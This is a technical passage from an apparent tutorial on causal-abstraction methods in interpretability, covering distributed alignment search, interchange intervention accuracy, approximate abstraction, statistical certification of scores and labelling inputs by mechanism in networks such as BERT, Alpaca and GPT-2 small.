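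The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. With 0, 1 as the base and 1, 1 as the source, the algorithm predicts that copying the first input from the source will change the output to "true". Copying neuron h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output remains "false". In the rotated coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the first coordinate gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88, so the network outputs "true".

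The neuron-by-neuron alignment fails on two of the 32 interventions, which gives an IIA of 93.75 percent, while the rotated alignment succeeds on all of them. A score below 100 percent may therefore reflect a poor choice of S even when the algorithm is correct.

### Learning the rotation

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same 2023 paper introduced, learns it by gradient descent. The experimenter chooses a layer and a number of dimensions k for each variable, and starts from an arbitrary rotation R. For each training pair, the algorithm supplies the answer that the network should give after the intervention. The loss is

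Σ −log p(A(b, P ← s)),

where the sum runs over the training pairs and p is the probability that the network assigns to the algorithm's answer after the intervention. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce this loss, while the network's weights stay frozen. IIA itself would not work as a training signal, because a tiny turn of the rotation usually leaves every answer unchanged and so gives no direction in which to improve.

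The alternative is to test many groups of neurons one at a time. Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing every set of 32 neurons in a layer of 768 would take about 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds. Their DAS run on the same model took 1,105 seconds (about 18 minutes). They restrict R to a rotation, although the definition allows any invertible map.

In DAS, the experimenter chooses k. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version that removes this choice. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, which controls how much of that coordinate comes from the source. The boundaries between the coordinates of different variables are also learned, and the weights move towards 0 or 1 during training. For the final test, the experimenter rounds each weight to 0 or 1, so every coordinate comes entirely from the base or entirely from a source.

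Researchers still use DAS on language models, but they don't always score it the same way. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) reports IIA. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) instead compares the rise in the source label's probability with the fall in the base label's probability. This score can register a shift too small to change the model's answer, so its values are not comparable with IIA.

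### Why the test needs new pairs

DAS selects the rotation that best fits the candidate algorithm on the training pairs, so the algorithm's score on those pairs is biased upwards. The fair test is to freeze the rotation and measure IIA on pairs not used in training.

How much this matters depends on how many numbers the search can adjust. A rotation in 16 dimensions has 120 adjustable numbers, which can hardly memorise hundreds of thousands of pairs. A rotation in 768 dimensions has almost 295,000. Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that Wu and colleagues studied, has 4,096 activations at each token position in a layer, so its rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries.

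Networks with random weights show the risk, since they have learned no algorithm for DAS to find. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks that performed at chance. It could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it did so when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on an untrained 7-billion-parameter model and got an IIA of up to 69 percent, compared with the 66 percent that always giving the most common answer would have scored. When they changed the prompts, the IIA fell to zero.

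Testing on new pairs of the same kind of prompt may not expose such accidents. A stronger test is to change something that should not affect the variable, such as the wording of the prompt or the format of the answer. A rotation that has found a real variable should still work after the change.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* gives an example of a clear failure in its search for the carry in addition. Boundless DAS produced the exact predicted answer on only 1.6 percent of held-out pairs for one version of the model and 12.5 percent for another. Scores were also low, at 3.1 and 9.4 percent, on the tuning set used to choose among training runs. These results are evidence against the particular subspaces that DAS found, but they do not rule out a carry variable elsewhere because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the method can miss a variable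 that the network stores in a highly non-linear form.

### What DAS found in 2023

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a three-layer network that they had trained to perform the matching task from the previous section without errors. Their main candidate was the algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results. In the first layer, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100 percent. A direct search for alignments with groups of neurons reached at most 60 percent, and the neuron-based alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 73 percent. A rival candidate that stores only the identity of the first object stayed near the chance level of 50 percent.

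These figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs. Memorisation is unlikely to explain them, because there were 640,000 training pairs and the hidden layer had 16 neurons. Memorisation is a greater concern in the paper's other experiment, on a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, which learned a rotation in 768 dimensions from at most 24,000 training pairs.

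The BERT experiment also showed that a high score can mislead about the mechanism. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that appeared to store whether the first word implies the second, again with an IIA of 100 percent. The experimenters then ran DAS inside this subspace and found that it split almost perfectly into smaller parts that encoded the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98 percent. BERT had apparently not yet computed the relation, and the subspace was what they call a "data structure" holding both words. The same test on the matching network scored near chance, which suggests that this network had replaced the objects with a representation of whether they match.

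S may hold X and Y separately and still pass as X + Y, so this follow-up copies smaller parts of S alone. With the base 1, 2, 3 and the source 4, 6, 9, copying all of S gives 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 whether S holds the sum or the two separate numbers. If copying some smaller part gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, that part carries X, and the network has not yet added the two numbers there. Labeling that layer "X and Y first" would then be premature.

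Wu and colleagues moved from small, specially trained networks to Alpaca, which they used unmodified. They prompted the model to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, and it answered correctly 85 percent of the time. They compared four candidate algorithms that each solve the task perfectly.

| Inner variables of the candidate | Highest IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 |
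| Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper price | 0.86 |
| The midpoint between the two prices | 0.70 |
| The pair of prices as a single interval | 0.72 |

With random rotations, the first two candidates score about 0.50 and the others about 0.60, so the gap between the good and bad candidates is larger than it appears from the raw figures. Each figure is the highest over all the layers and token positions tested. The top score exceeds the model's own accuracy because an intervention can occasionally correct one of the model's mistakes.

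The alignments also generalized to changed prompts. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation with a price range of 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, and it scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on a range of 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. With irrelevant text in front of the prompt, or with "True" and "False" in place of "Yes" and "No", the highest IIA for the two-boundary candidate was 0.83. The subspace for each variable took up only 5 to 10 percent of the dimensions. This is good evidence that Alpaca compares the amount with the prices in a consistent place. However, both boundary candidates fit, and neither specifies how the model makes the comparison.

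## What does a success rate below 100 percent establish?

The best of the four candidate algorithms for Alpaca failed on one intervention in ten. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a candidate that succeeds on 70 percent of interchange interventions is mostly right, or could still be a completely misleading account of the network. Exact abstraction can't settle this, because a single failure rules it out. A graded answer requires a measure of how far the network departs from the algorithm, and reasonable measures can disagree.

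### Measuring the distance between network and algorithm

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern named approximate abstraction as their next goal. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) then defined it in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*. They had in mind models like the ideal gas law, which is useful even though real gases deviate from it.

Their definition keeps the two routes of the exact theory, one through the network and one through the algorithm, but the results no longer have to be equal. Instead, one measures the distance between them and takes the largest distance over all inputs b and all permitted interventions i:

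d(L, H) = max over i, b of dist( τ(Lᵢ(b)), H_ω(i)(b) ).

H is an α-approximate abstraction of L if this distance is at most α, and α = 0 gives the exact definition. Researchers choose dist and can give zero weight to variables they don't care about. The distance is between states of the algorithm because a small difference in activations may correspond to a large difference between those states.

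Measuring error by the worst case can be too strict. For example, one could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but thermostat users don't need to allow for that. Beckers and colleagues therefore add measures that average the error over background conditions, or that give the probability that it is at least some size β. Another measure weights the different ways of carrying out the same high-level intervention by their likelihood.

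Geiger and colleagues put all such measures into one form with three parts: a function Sim that compares two states of the algorithm, a probability distribution ℙ over interventions, and a statistic 𝕊 that turns the individual comparisons into one number. The score is

𝕊 over i ~ ℙ of Sim( τ(Solve(Lᵢ)), Solve(H_ω(i)) ).

For IIA, Sim is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and 𝕊 is the mean. The experimenter still has to choose ℙ. If Sim is a distance and 𝕊 is the maximum, the result measures the worst case.

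### When the average and the worst case disagree

Suppose we test two adding networks against "X and Y first" on all million pairs. In the first, only one source input causes errors. On 7, 8, 9, S takes a state that later layers treat as a 2, so any base that receives this state gets an answer 13 too low. In the second, copying S from any input other than the base makes the answer one too high.

| Measure | One bad source | Off by one |
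|---|---|---|
| IIA | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Average distance between outputs | 0.013 | 0.999 |
| Largest distance between outputs | 13 | 1 |
| Share of pairs wrong by 2 or more | 0.1% | 0% |

The network with the bad source scores far better on IIA, while the off-by-one network scores better on largest distance. Neither measure is right for every purpose. In the off-by-one network, S plainly carries X + Y, even though the IIA is only 0.1 percent. Someone looking for a backdoor would want to find the bad source in the other network, but could easily miss it because the IIA is 99.9 percent.

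The weighted version falls in between. Sixty of the 1,000 inputs have X + Y = 15, so an experimenter who wants to set P to 15 can copy S from any of them. If the experimenter picks one at random, the average error in the network with the bad source is 13/60, or about 0.22.

### The choice of pairs changes the score

Suppose a share q of the sampled pairs does not separate the candidate from its rival, and the network passes all of these. If it also passes a share s of the separating pairs, then

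IIA = q + (1 − q)s.

If the rival is exactly right, s is zero and the IIA equals q. For example, on a network where S holds Y + Z, "X and Y first" would score 70 percent instead of 6.7 percent if 70 percent of the test pairs failed to separate the two hypotheses. An IIA of 90 percent corresponds to 80 percent success on separating pairs if q is 0.5, but 50 percent if q is 0.8.

The success rate also depends on how many units the intervention changes. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compressed a classifier of handwritten digits by keeping the 256 units that varied most in a layer of 512. He then swapped units' values between images, in both the original and the compressed network, and checked whether their answers agreed. When each retained unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, the networks agreed on 99.0 percent of trials. At 50 percent, the same two networks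 agreed on 68.9 percent.

### What to compare the score with

A success rate means little unless it is compared with the rate a worthless hypothesis would get. In the adding task, always answering 16 would match the algorithm's prediction on 7.5 percent of random pairs, while guessing in a balanced yes-or-no task would match on 50 percent.

Another baseline is the untouched network. The experimenter runs the base input without any intervention and compares the answer with what the algorithm predicts after the intervention. In the adding task, the two match on 6.7 percent of pairs, those where the algorithm predicts no change. The earlier two-neuron network had an IIA of 81.25 percent, but it would score 75 percent untouched, so the intervention added only 6.25 percentage points.

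Unmodified runs can also reveal numerical noise. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) includes an unmodified run in every batch and measures effects against it. Where the study used low-precision arithmetic, changing only the batch size and the way the model was run shifted measurements by up to 0.125 to 0.5 logits (raw output scores), depending on the model.

Intervening on a random subspace with the same number of dimensions tests whether the location matters, but one random draw isn't enough. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared a circuit of six attention heads in a particle-physics classifier with 200 random sets of six. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the circuit scored 0.953 and the random sets averaged 0.869. Eight of the 200 scored at least as high as the circuit.

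Random subspaces also tend to carry less of the model's activity than the subspace under study, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges about its own control. Beating such a control may show only that the model uses the chosen subspace heavily. The comparison is even more lenient for DAS, because DAS trains the chosen subspace to produce the right answers and the random subspace is untrained.

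Copying the layer's entire state also provides an upper reference point. If base and source have the same Z, this copy should have the full effect of changing X + Y. If a subspace does better, part of its success must come from the search. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds that this happens often, reporting 16,489 test settings inside networks where a DAS subspace had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state. In 8,800 of them, the subspace also had significantly higher accuracy, with a median of 0.33 compared with 0.16 for the whole state. In 322 others, both accuracies were perfect, so accuracy could not show the larger effect.

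### How precise is 70 percent?

If 140 out of 200 independent pairs succeed, the usual 95 percent interval has a half-width of

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.064.

The true score could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 76 percent. To halve this interval, one needs four times as many pairs.

The formula fails when pairs share inputs. Suppose the 200 pairs use only ten sources, each copied into 20 bases. If a source that works for one base tends to work for others, the 20 results partly repeat each other. Let ρ be the correlation between two results with the same source. The effective number of pairs is then

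200 / (1 + 19ρ).

If results that share a source have a correlation of ρ = 0.2, the sample is equivalent to about 42 independent pairs, and the interval widens to 14 percentage points either way. If each source either always works or always fails, there are only ten independent results, and the interval widens to about 28 points either way.

The simplest remedy is to use each input in only one pair. Another is to estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole groups of related results. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robotics study, does this by grouping repeated trials of the same scene. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* resamples pairs without adjusting for shared problems when it tests whether effects transfer between problems, so those intervals may be too narrow. Pîslar and colleagues avoid sampling error in the adding task by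 testing every pair of the 1,000 possible inputs, which is rarely feasible for language.

Searching for the best alignment biases the reported score upward. Suppose an experimenter tests 72 places in a network (12 layers times six token positions) on 200 pairs each, and the true IIA is 50 percent everywhere. If the errors are independent, the best of the 72 scores will be between 58 and 59 percent on average. Retesting the best-scoring place on a fresh set of pairs removes this bias. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5 percent error among the 72 places, also guards against it, but widens each interval from about 7 points either way to about 12.

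### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Experimenters often check results as they come in and stop when the score seems good enough. An ordinary 95 percent interval doesn't account for this, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true score. Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), instead uses a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after every test. The probability that all of these intervals contain the true score is at least 95 percent, so the guarantee holds whenever the experimenter stops.

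The simpler version of CIF spreads the 5 percent error over all possible stopping times. After n tests, with δ = 0.05, its half-width is

√( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n ), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²).

This is expensive. For 200 pairs it comes to 19 points either way.

The other version uses betting. For each possible true score m, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next result will be above or below m. A result Y with stake λ multiplies the gambler's capital by 1 + λ(Y − m). If m is the true score, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5 percent. CIF therefore rules out every m for which the capital has reached 20 dollars. The interval of remaining scores shrinks quickly when results vary little, as they do when nearly all interventions succeed.

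The guarantee holds only if each test yields a number between 0 and 1 and the experimenter draws inputs and interventions independently, from distributions stated in advance. They may sample more heavily where they suspect failures if they choose the sampling rule before seeing the next result and reweight the results afterwards. They must also fix the candidate and alignment beforehand or correct for having searched for them. If all the pairs come from a pool of 50 prompts, the guarantee covers only the score on those 50, even after 10,000 random draws.

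In the digit experiment, no compressed network reached a score of 90 percent when half the units were swapped. With the milder swaps, the betting method certified a score of at least 90 percent for the network described above after 64 tests, while the simpler version took 1,141. In 500 repeated runs per setting, with frequent checks and early stopping, nominal 95 percent betting intervals contained the true score 96.6 percent of the time.

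Sampling more heavily where failures seemed likely did not clearly help. Across five random seeds, ordinary sampling took a median of 88 tests to show that a poor abstraction scored below 70 percent, while a sampler that learned from past failures took 118. To certify a borderline abstraction at 90 percent, ordinary sampling took a median of 1,217 tests and the learning sampler took 3,800.

Asiaee also tested circuits in GPT-2 small, which had to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the name of the person who receives a drink. He ran the model on corrupted prompts, restored the circuit's activations from the normal run, and measured how much of the preference for the right name returned. Five circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads recovered 96 to 97 percent. Using betting, he certified at least 90 percent recovery for each circuit within 118 tests.

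### What does a 90 percent threshold license?

Suppose an experimenter certifies an IIA of at least 90 percent for "X and Y first" on uniformly drawn pairs. They can then expect the network to match the algorithm at least nine times in ten on new pairs drawn the same way, and they can reject the hypothesis that S holds only Y + Z. The certificate does not guarantee any level of accuracy on pairs drawn differently.

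Passing a threshold also doesn't show that a candidate is the only good one. All five GPT-2 circuits pass the 90 percent threshold, although the largest has more than four times as many heads as the smallest. A lower threshold can be even less selective. In a logic task with two possible answers, Pîslar and colleagues found that every candidate they compared could cover all 64 inputs at a threshold of 80 percent. Asiaee points out that CIF addresses how accurately one has estimated a score, but doesn't establish whether the abstraction captures the causal structure of interest.

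Geiger and colleagues let users choose the cutoff for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), because some uses may require a perfect match on certain inputs. Labeling the mechanism behind an output is a demanding use of this kind. With 1,000 sources, an IIA of 90 percent could mean that every source fails on a tenth of the bases, or that 100 sources fail on all of them.

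## How can results on pairs of inputs give a label to a single input?

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, but a mechanism label applies to only one. If copying S from the run on 4, 6, 9 (the source) into the run on 1, 2, 3 (the base) gives the wrong answer, either input could be responsible. A success is evidence that S carried X + Y on the source input and that later layers take X + Y from S on the base input. A label for 1, 2, 3 needs both kinds of evidence, so 1, 2, 3 must be tested as both a base and a source, paired with many other inputs.

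Success in both roles would still not prove that the network relied on S in its ordinary run on 1, 2, 3. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that an average effect of changing S doesn't show that S was necessary on a specific input, or that no other part of the network could have done the same job. S was necessary on a specific input if disabling it would have changed the output for that input.

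The existing methods sort inputs into groups within which a candidate algorithm correctly predicts the results of interchange interventions. Each input gets its label only from the group it belongs to.

### The largest set without a failure

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, looked for groups of inputs on which a candidate algorithm never fails. Their task, which the later BERT experiment with DAS also used, has pairs of sentences that differ in a single word. "Dance" implies "move", but "not move" implies "not dance". The candidate algorithm therefore stores the relation between the two words and reverses it if the sentences contain "not".

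They fine-tuned BERT on this task, picked the most promising of 36 places in the network, and ran about 7 million interventions there, one for every ordered pair of their 2,678 examples. They then drew a graph that joins two examples if the interventions between them succeed in both directions. In a clique, or perfect set, every two examples are joined, so the candidate correctly predicts the result of every intervention within the set.

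Geiger and colleagues found four large perfect sets, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 members, which together cover 9 percent of the examples. Larger ones may exist, because the search was a simple greedy one and finding the largest clique in a graph is NP-complete (no known method is fast on every large graph). The sets are very unlikely to have arisen by chance. If each pair in a graph of this size were joined with probability one half, the expected number of cliques of any given size above 20 would be less than 10⁻⁸. The largest set also contained only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the data, so its members had related meanings.

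A perfect set gives no evidence for the algorithm if the two words stand in the same relation in every member. The algorithm then predicts no change for any pair, so every test is passed even if the copied activations have no effect on the output. Geiger and colleagues therefore accepted only sets that contained both relations. In their 2021 study of a harder language task, with 1,000 sampled examples and a million ordered pairs, they required at least one impactful pair. This requirement is weak. A set with 97 examples of one relation and one of the other would meet it, although only 97 of its 4,753 pairs combine the two relations and so test anything.

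Perfect sets are also fragile, because a single failed intervention keeps two inputs out of the same set. Suppose interventions on an adding network fail whenever the input 7, 8, 9 is the base or the source, and never otherwise. Dropping that input leaves a perfect set of 999. If one intervention in a thousand instead fails at random on a second network, that network has the higher IIA (99.9 percent, compared with 99.8), but its largest perfect set would contain only about 610 of the 1,000 inputs. Pîslar and colleagues considered this kind of evaluation too rigid and replaced it with one that tolerates some failures.

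### Evaluation graphs

Their evaluation graph for a candidate has one node for each input. The edge between two inputs has a weight of 1 if the interventions succeed in both directions, 0.5 if only one succeeds, and 0 if both fail. The IIA of a set of m inputs is the average weight of its edges,

IIA = 2 · Σ w(i, j) / (m(m − 1)),

where the sum runs over all pairs in the set. No input is paired with itself, so the free passes that inflated the score of the two-neuron network don't count here.

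The graph contains more information than the IIA, which is the average of its edge weights. Take four inputs, A, B, C and D. In one network, interchange interventions among A, B and C succeed in both directions, while those between D and the other three fail in both directions. Three edges have a weight of 1 and three have a weight of 0, so the IIA is 50 percent. In another network, interventions on every pair succeed in only one direction, so all six edges have a weight of 0.5 and the IIA is also 50 percent.

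If we require an IIA of 100 percent within the labelled set, we can label A, B and C in the first network. We can label none in the second, because even a set of two inputs has an IIA of only 50 percent. If we accept 50 percent, all four inputs get the label in both networks, even though D passed no tests in the first.

### Assigning inputs to candidates

Pîslar and colleagues use these graphs to divide the inputs among several candidates:

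1. For each candidate, train DAS on all the inputs to find a subspace S for its inner variable.
2. Run the interventions on every pair of inputs and build one evaluation graph per candidate.
3. Choose a faithfulness threshold λ, such as 90 percent.
4. For each candidate, sort the unassigned inputs by how well connected they are. Add them to a set one at a time, leaving out any input that would bring the set's IIA below λ.
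5. Assign the largest of these sets to its candidate and take its inputs out of the graphs.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until no candidate can take any more inputs.

Any remaining inputs go to the trivial model, a candidate that specifies no intermediate steps, so these inputs are in effect unlabelled. In the adding task, the trivial model is "All at once". It predicts that copying P makes the network return the source's answer, which must happen if the copied part carries everything the output depends on.

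The resulting combined causal model contains the inner variables of all the candidates, but it activates only those of the candidate to which the current input belongs and sets the others to null. In the paper's example, the network adds X and Y first if X is at most 3, Y and Z first if X is between 4 and 6, and all three at once if X is larger. On the input 2, 3, 4, the variable for X + Y is 5 and the other two are null. On 5, 3, 4, the variable for Y + Z is 7 and the other two are null.

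The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs that it does not assign to the trivial model. In the example, the strength is 60 percent, because X is 6 or less on 600 of the 1,000 inputs. There is a tradeoff between strength and faithfulness. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength. If every input is instead assigned to "X and Y first", the strength is 100 percent, but all of that model's failures are included. The threshold λ controls this tradeoff. A lower λ gives labels to more inputs, but the evidence for each label is weaker.

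This procedure also leaves some of a combined model's predictions untested. Suppose we copy the variable for X + Y from the run on 2, 3, 4 into the run on 5, 3, 4. The combined model predicts no change, because the second input doesn't use that variable. If we copy in the opposite direction, the model makes no prediction, because the variable is null on 5, 3, 4. The threshold applies only to pairs within a group, so a combined model can meet it even if interventions between groups don't match its predictions. A high score therefore indicates that the inputs within each group are alike, but not whether the groups differ.

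### Two experiments with GPT-2 small

Pîslar and colleagues compared seven candidates for the adding task: the three orders of addition, "All at once", and three whose inner variable is X, Y or Z alone. Each of the last three describes a layer that has not yet added that number to anything. DAS could locate X, Y and Z separately up to layer 4. At layer 11, only the trivial model still fitted. Between those layers, the partial sums and the single numbers all had intermediate scores.

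They then labelled the 1,000 inputs at layer 7, using thresholds of 100, 95, 90 and 80 percent. At the high thresholds, combinations labelled more inputs than their members did alone. This held for X or Y combined with X + Y, for Z combined with Y + Z, and for Z combined with X + Z. Combining all the candidates gave the greatest strength. At 80 percent, the advantage disappeared.

Some of these labels describe how much of the computation the network has finished by a given layer, rather than which mechanism it uses. An input labelled "X" at layer 7 may be labelled "X + Y" at layer 8, once the network has done the addition. To find the order of addition on that input, one would have to follow its label through several layers.

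The other task was Boolean logic. The prompt has the form OP₁(OP₂(X) B OP₃(Y)), where each OP either negates its argument or leaves it alone, and B is "and" or "or". X and Y are true or false, so there are 64 inputs. One method of solving the task works from the inside out. Another uses De Morgan's laws to push the outer negation inwards, so that not(not-X and Y) becomes X or not-Y. Each method has its own intermediate values, such as X′ = OP₂(X) for the first and V = OP₁(OP₂(X)) for the second.

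At layer 10 and a threshold of 100 percent, no single candidate in the reported comparisons covered more than about half the inputs. Combining X′ with either X or OP₂ raised coverage to 75 percent, and combining OP₂ with V raised it to 88 percent.

An intervention with no effect would achieve much of these gains. Suppose that copying S never changes GPT-2's answer. The candidate with inner variable X′ still passes on any two inputs with the same X′, because it predicts no change for them. Half of the inputs have a true X′, so they form a perfect set of 32. Of the other 32 inputs, 16 share the same OP₂ and form a perfect set for the candidate with inner variable OP₂. With one set per candidate, the two sets cover 48 of the 64 inputs, or 75 percent.

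Coverage of 50 percent for one candidate and 75 percent for two is not evidence that the interventions on GPT-2 had an effect, though they may have had one. The 88 percent for OP₂ and V is more informative, since by the same count interventions with no effect would give that combination only 75 percent. The assignment procedure has no equivalent of the earlier rule that a set must include impactful pairs, and it needs one when variables have only two values. The adding task is much less exposed to this problem, because an intervention with no effect would assign a candidate at most 100 of the 1,000 inputs, such as those where X + Y is 11.

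### Groups that share a value

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use a similar graph to find where and why a candidate fails. They join two inputs only if the interchange succeeds in both directions, so the network with one-way successes would have no edges. They then look for groups in which at least 98 percent of the pairs are joined. The search starts separately from each of the ten best-connected inputs, keeps adding whichever input leaves the group most densely connected, and returns the largest group it finds.

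In one experiment, GPT-2 small learned to evaluate "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each o is a true-or-false comparison between two tokens. The candidate's only variable was the final answer, and its IIA at one place in layer 7 was about 78 percent. The inputs fell into two groups, and IIA was high for pairs within a group and low for pairs across groups. "o₁ and o₂" was always false in one group and always true in the other.

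Neither group supports the label "the final answer is stored here". When "o₁ and o₂" is false, the answer is the same as o₃, so the test can't distinguish a place that holds only o₃ from one that holds the answer. When "o₁ and o₂" is true, the answer is always true, so copying it from one input to another tests nothing. Li and colleagues used the groups as clues to a better candidate. They correctly concluded that the candidate lacked a variable for "o₁ and o₂", added it, repeated the procedure, and arrived at the full algorithm. Someone who treated the groups as mechanism labels would have mislabelled the inputs in the first group and had no evidence about those in the second.

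The same thing happened in an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. The candidate's variable was the language spoken in a city, and the IIA on new pairs was only 14.3 percent. But the procedure found dense groups with an IIA of around 98 percent, which corresponded almost exactly to English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. Within such a group, the candidate predicts that copying the language from one city to another changes nothing, so the high score is little evidence that the subspace carries the language. A group's score should therefore come with the share of its pairs on which the candidate predicts a change.

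Li and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which group a new input belongs to. For the city languages, a classifier using the model's internal features was right 90 percent of the time. A classifier's label is a prediction of how the interventions would turn out, and it can be checked by running them. Testing a new input against 100 members of a group, in both directions, takes 200 interventions.

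### A contest at one site

The assignment procedure tests each candidate at its own site. DAS finds one subspace for X + Y and another for Y + Z, and the two tests copy different activations, so both candidates can pass on the same pair without contradiction. In the adding network, for example, the candidates for X, Y and Z all fitted the early layers, each in its own subspace. If two candidates fit an input, the procedure still assigns the input to only one, and which one may depend on small differences between their scores on other inputs.

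Alternatively, the experimenter can copy one set of activations once and compare the network's answer with the predictions of all the candidate algorithms. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the term "counterfactual label" for the output that an algorithm predicts after an intervention. With the base 1, 2, 3 and the source 4, 6, 9, the X + Y candidate matches if the network answers 13, and no candidate matches if it answers 14. If the candidates all predict different outputs for a pair, at most one can match. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses this design to distinguish three ways language models retrieve a name from a list.

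Each intervention tests one pair of inputs, so labeling the input 1, 2, 3 takes many interventions. Suppose we use 1, 2, 3 as the base with 200 sources for which the candidates predict different answers, and the model's answer matches the prediction from X + Y 170 times, the prediction from Y + Z 5 times, and no candidate's prediction 25 times. That is good evidence that later layers take X + Y from this site when they process 1, 2, 3. Further interventions with 1, 2, 3 as the source would show whether the site also carries the right sum on that input.

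The choice of site can determine in advance which mechanism scores higher. A subspace that DAS has trained to carry X + Y favours X + Y, but an untrained site can also be biased. In GPT-2, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. At the token for Y, the network can already have computed X + Y, but it has no access to Z, so Y + Z can't score higher there. Pîslar and colleagues suspect that this asymmetry is why X + Y scored higher than the other partial sums. Copying the whole layer can't distinguish the mechanisms, because the network then returns the source's answer, 19, whatever the order of addition.

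A comparison of candidate mechanisms is therefore fair only at a site where each could have matched the model's output, and its result applies only to that site. A layer that still holds X, Y and Z separately can satisfy both orders of addition, each at a different site. One input can then get two labels, even though at most one candidate can match the output for any single patch.

### What the labels depend on

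An input's label can depend on which other inputs are in the pool. In the earlier network, A, B and C form a perfect set and D fails with all of them. If the pool also contains E, F and G, which succeed with D and with each other but fail with A, B and C, the largest perfect set becomes D, E, F and G. If each candidate gets only one set, D gains a label while A, B and C lose theirs, although the network processes all four as before. Geiger and colleagues found four separate sets for one algorithm at one site, which shows that this can happen in practice. The graph alone doesn't show whether the network follows the same algorithm in each set but encodes the variable differently, or whether the sets reflect a distinction that the algorithm lacks.

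The pool can also make candidates indistinguishable. *A Small Foundational Puzzle for Causal Theories of Mechanistic Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical model whose output depends on X₁ and not on X₂. If the only permitted inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), interchange interventions cannot show which of the two caused the output.

An edge weight of 0.5 doesn't show which direction succeeded. In the network with one-way successes, for example, copying might work from a later letter to an earlier one but not the reverse.

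| Input | Successes as source | Successes as base |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| C | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| D | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Each input succeeds in three of its six interventions, so the evaluation graph doesn't distinguish between them. On D, S seems to carry the right value, but later layers don't use it properly. On A, later layers use S properly, but it seems to carry the wrong value. Keeping two scores for each input, one per direction, would preserve this information without extra interventions, since the experimenter has to run both directions anyway.

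When an input fits two candidates, its label can depend on which candidate is assigned first. Suppose there are six inputs and a threshold of 100 percent. The first candidate succeeds in both directions on every pair among inputs 1 to 4 and fails on all other pairs. The second succeeds in both directions on every pair among inputs 4 to 6 and in one direction on all other pairs. If the candidate with the largest perfect set is assigned first, input 4 gets the first candidate's label. But the second candidate has the higher overall IIA (60 percent, compared with 40), so input 4 gets its label if the candidate with the highest IIA is assigned first. Pîslar and colleagues describe the first rule in their main text, while the worked example in their appendix starts with the candidate that has the highest IIA. Since input 4 fits both candidates perfectly within their sets, its label should report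 both.

The threshold applies to the average over a group, so a group can include inputs that shouldn't have the label. A group of 1,000 inputs can meet a 90 percent threshold even if as many as 51 of them fail every intervention with every other member, in both directions. At 80 percent, the number is 105. The greedy procedure would add these inputs last. If individual labels matter, each input should also have to reach the threshold on its own pairs.

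DAS learns each subspace from all the inputs together, including those that the candidate doesn't fit. Suppose the network adds X and Y first on every input, but stores the sum in one subspace on 700 inputs and in another on the remaining 300. If the pairs are random, both inputs come from the larger group in 49 percent of pairs and from the smaller group in only 9 percent. A search limited to one subspace will choose the one used for the larger group. The other 300 inputs then fail and lose their label, even though the network follows the same algorithm on them. Geiger and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that BERT might store the variable in different places for different inputs.

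One could learn a new alignment for each group, reassign the inputs, and repeat. That would help the 300 inputs, but it could also fit a wrong candidate to whichever inputs happen to suit it. As with any DAS score, the final labels would have to come from partner inputs that weren't used in training. The original procedure doesn't meet this standard either, because it trained each alignment for the adding task on 256,000 examples drawn from the same 1,000 inputs that appear in the evaluation graph.

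### When to give no label

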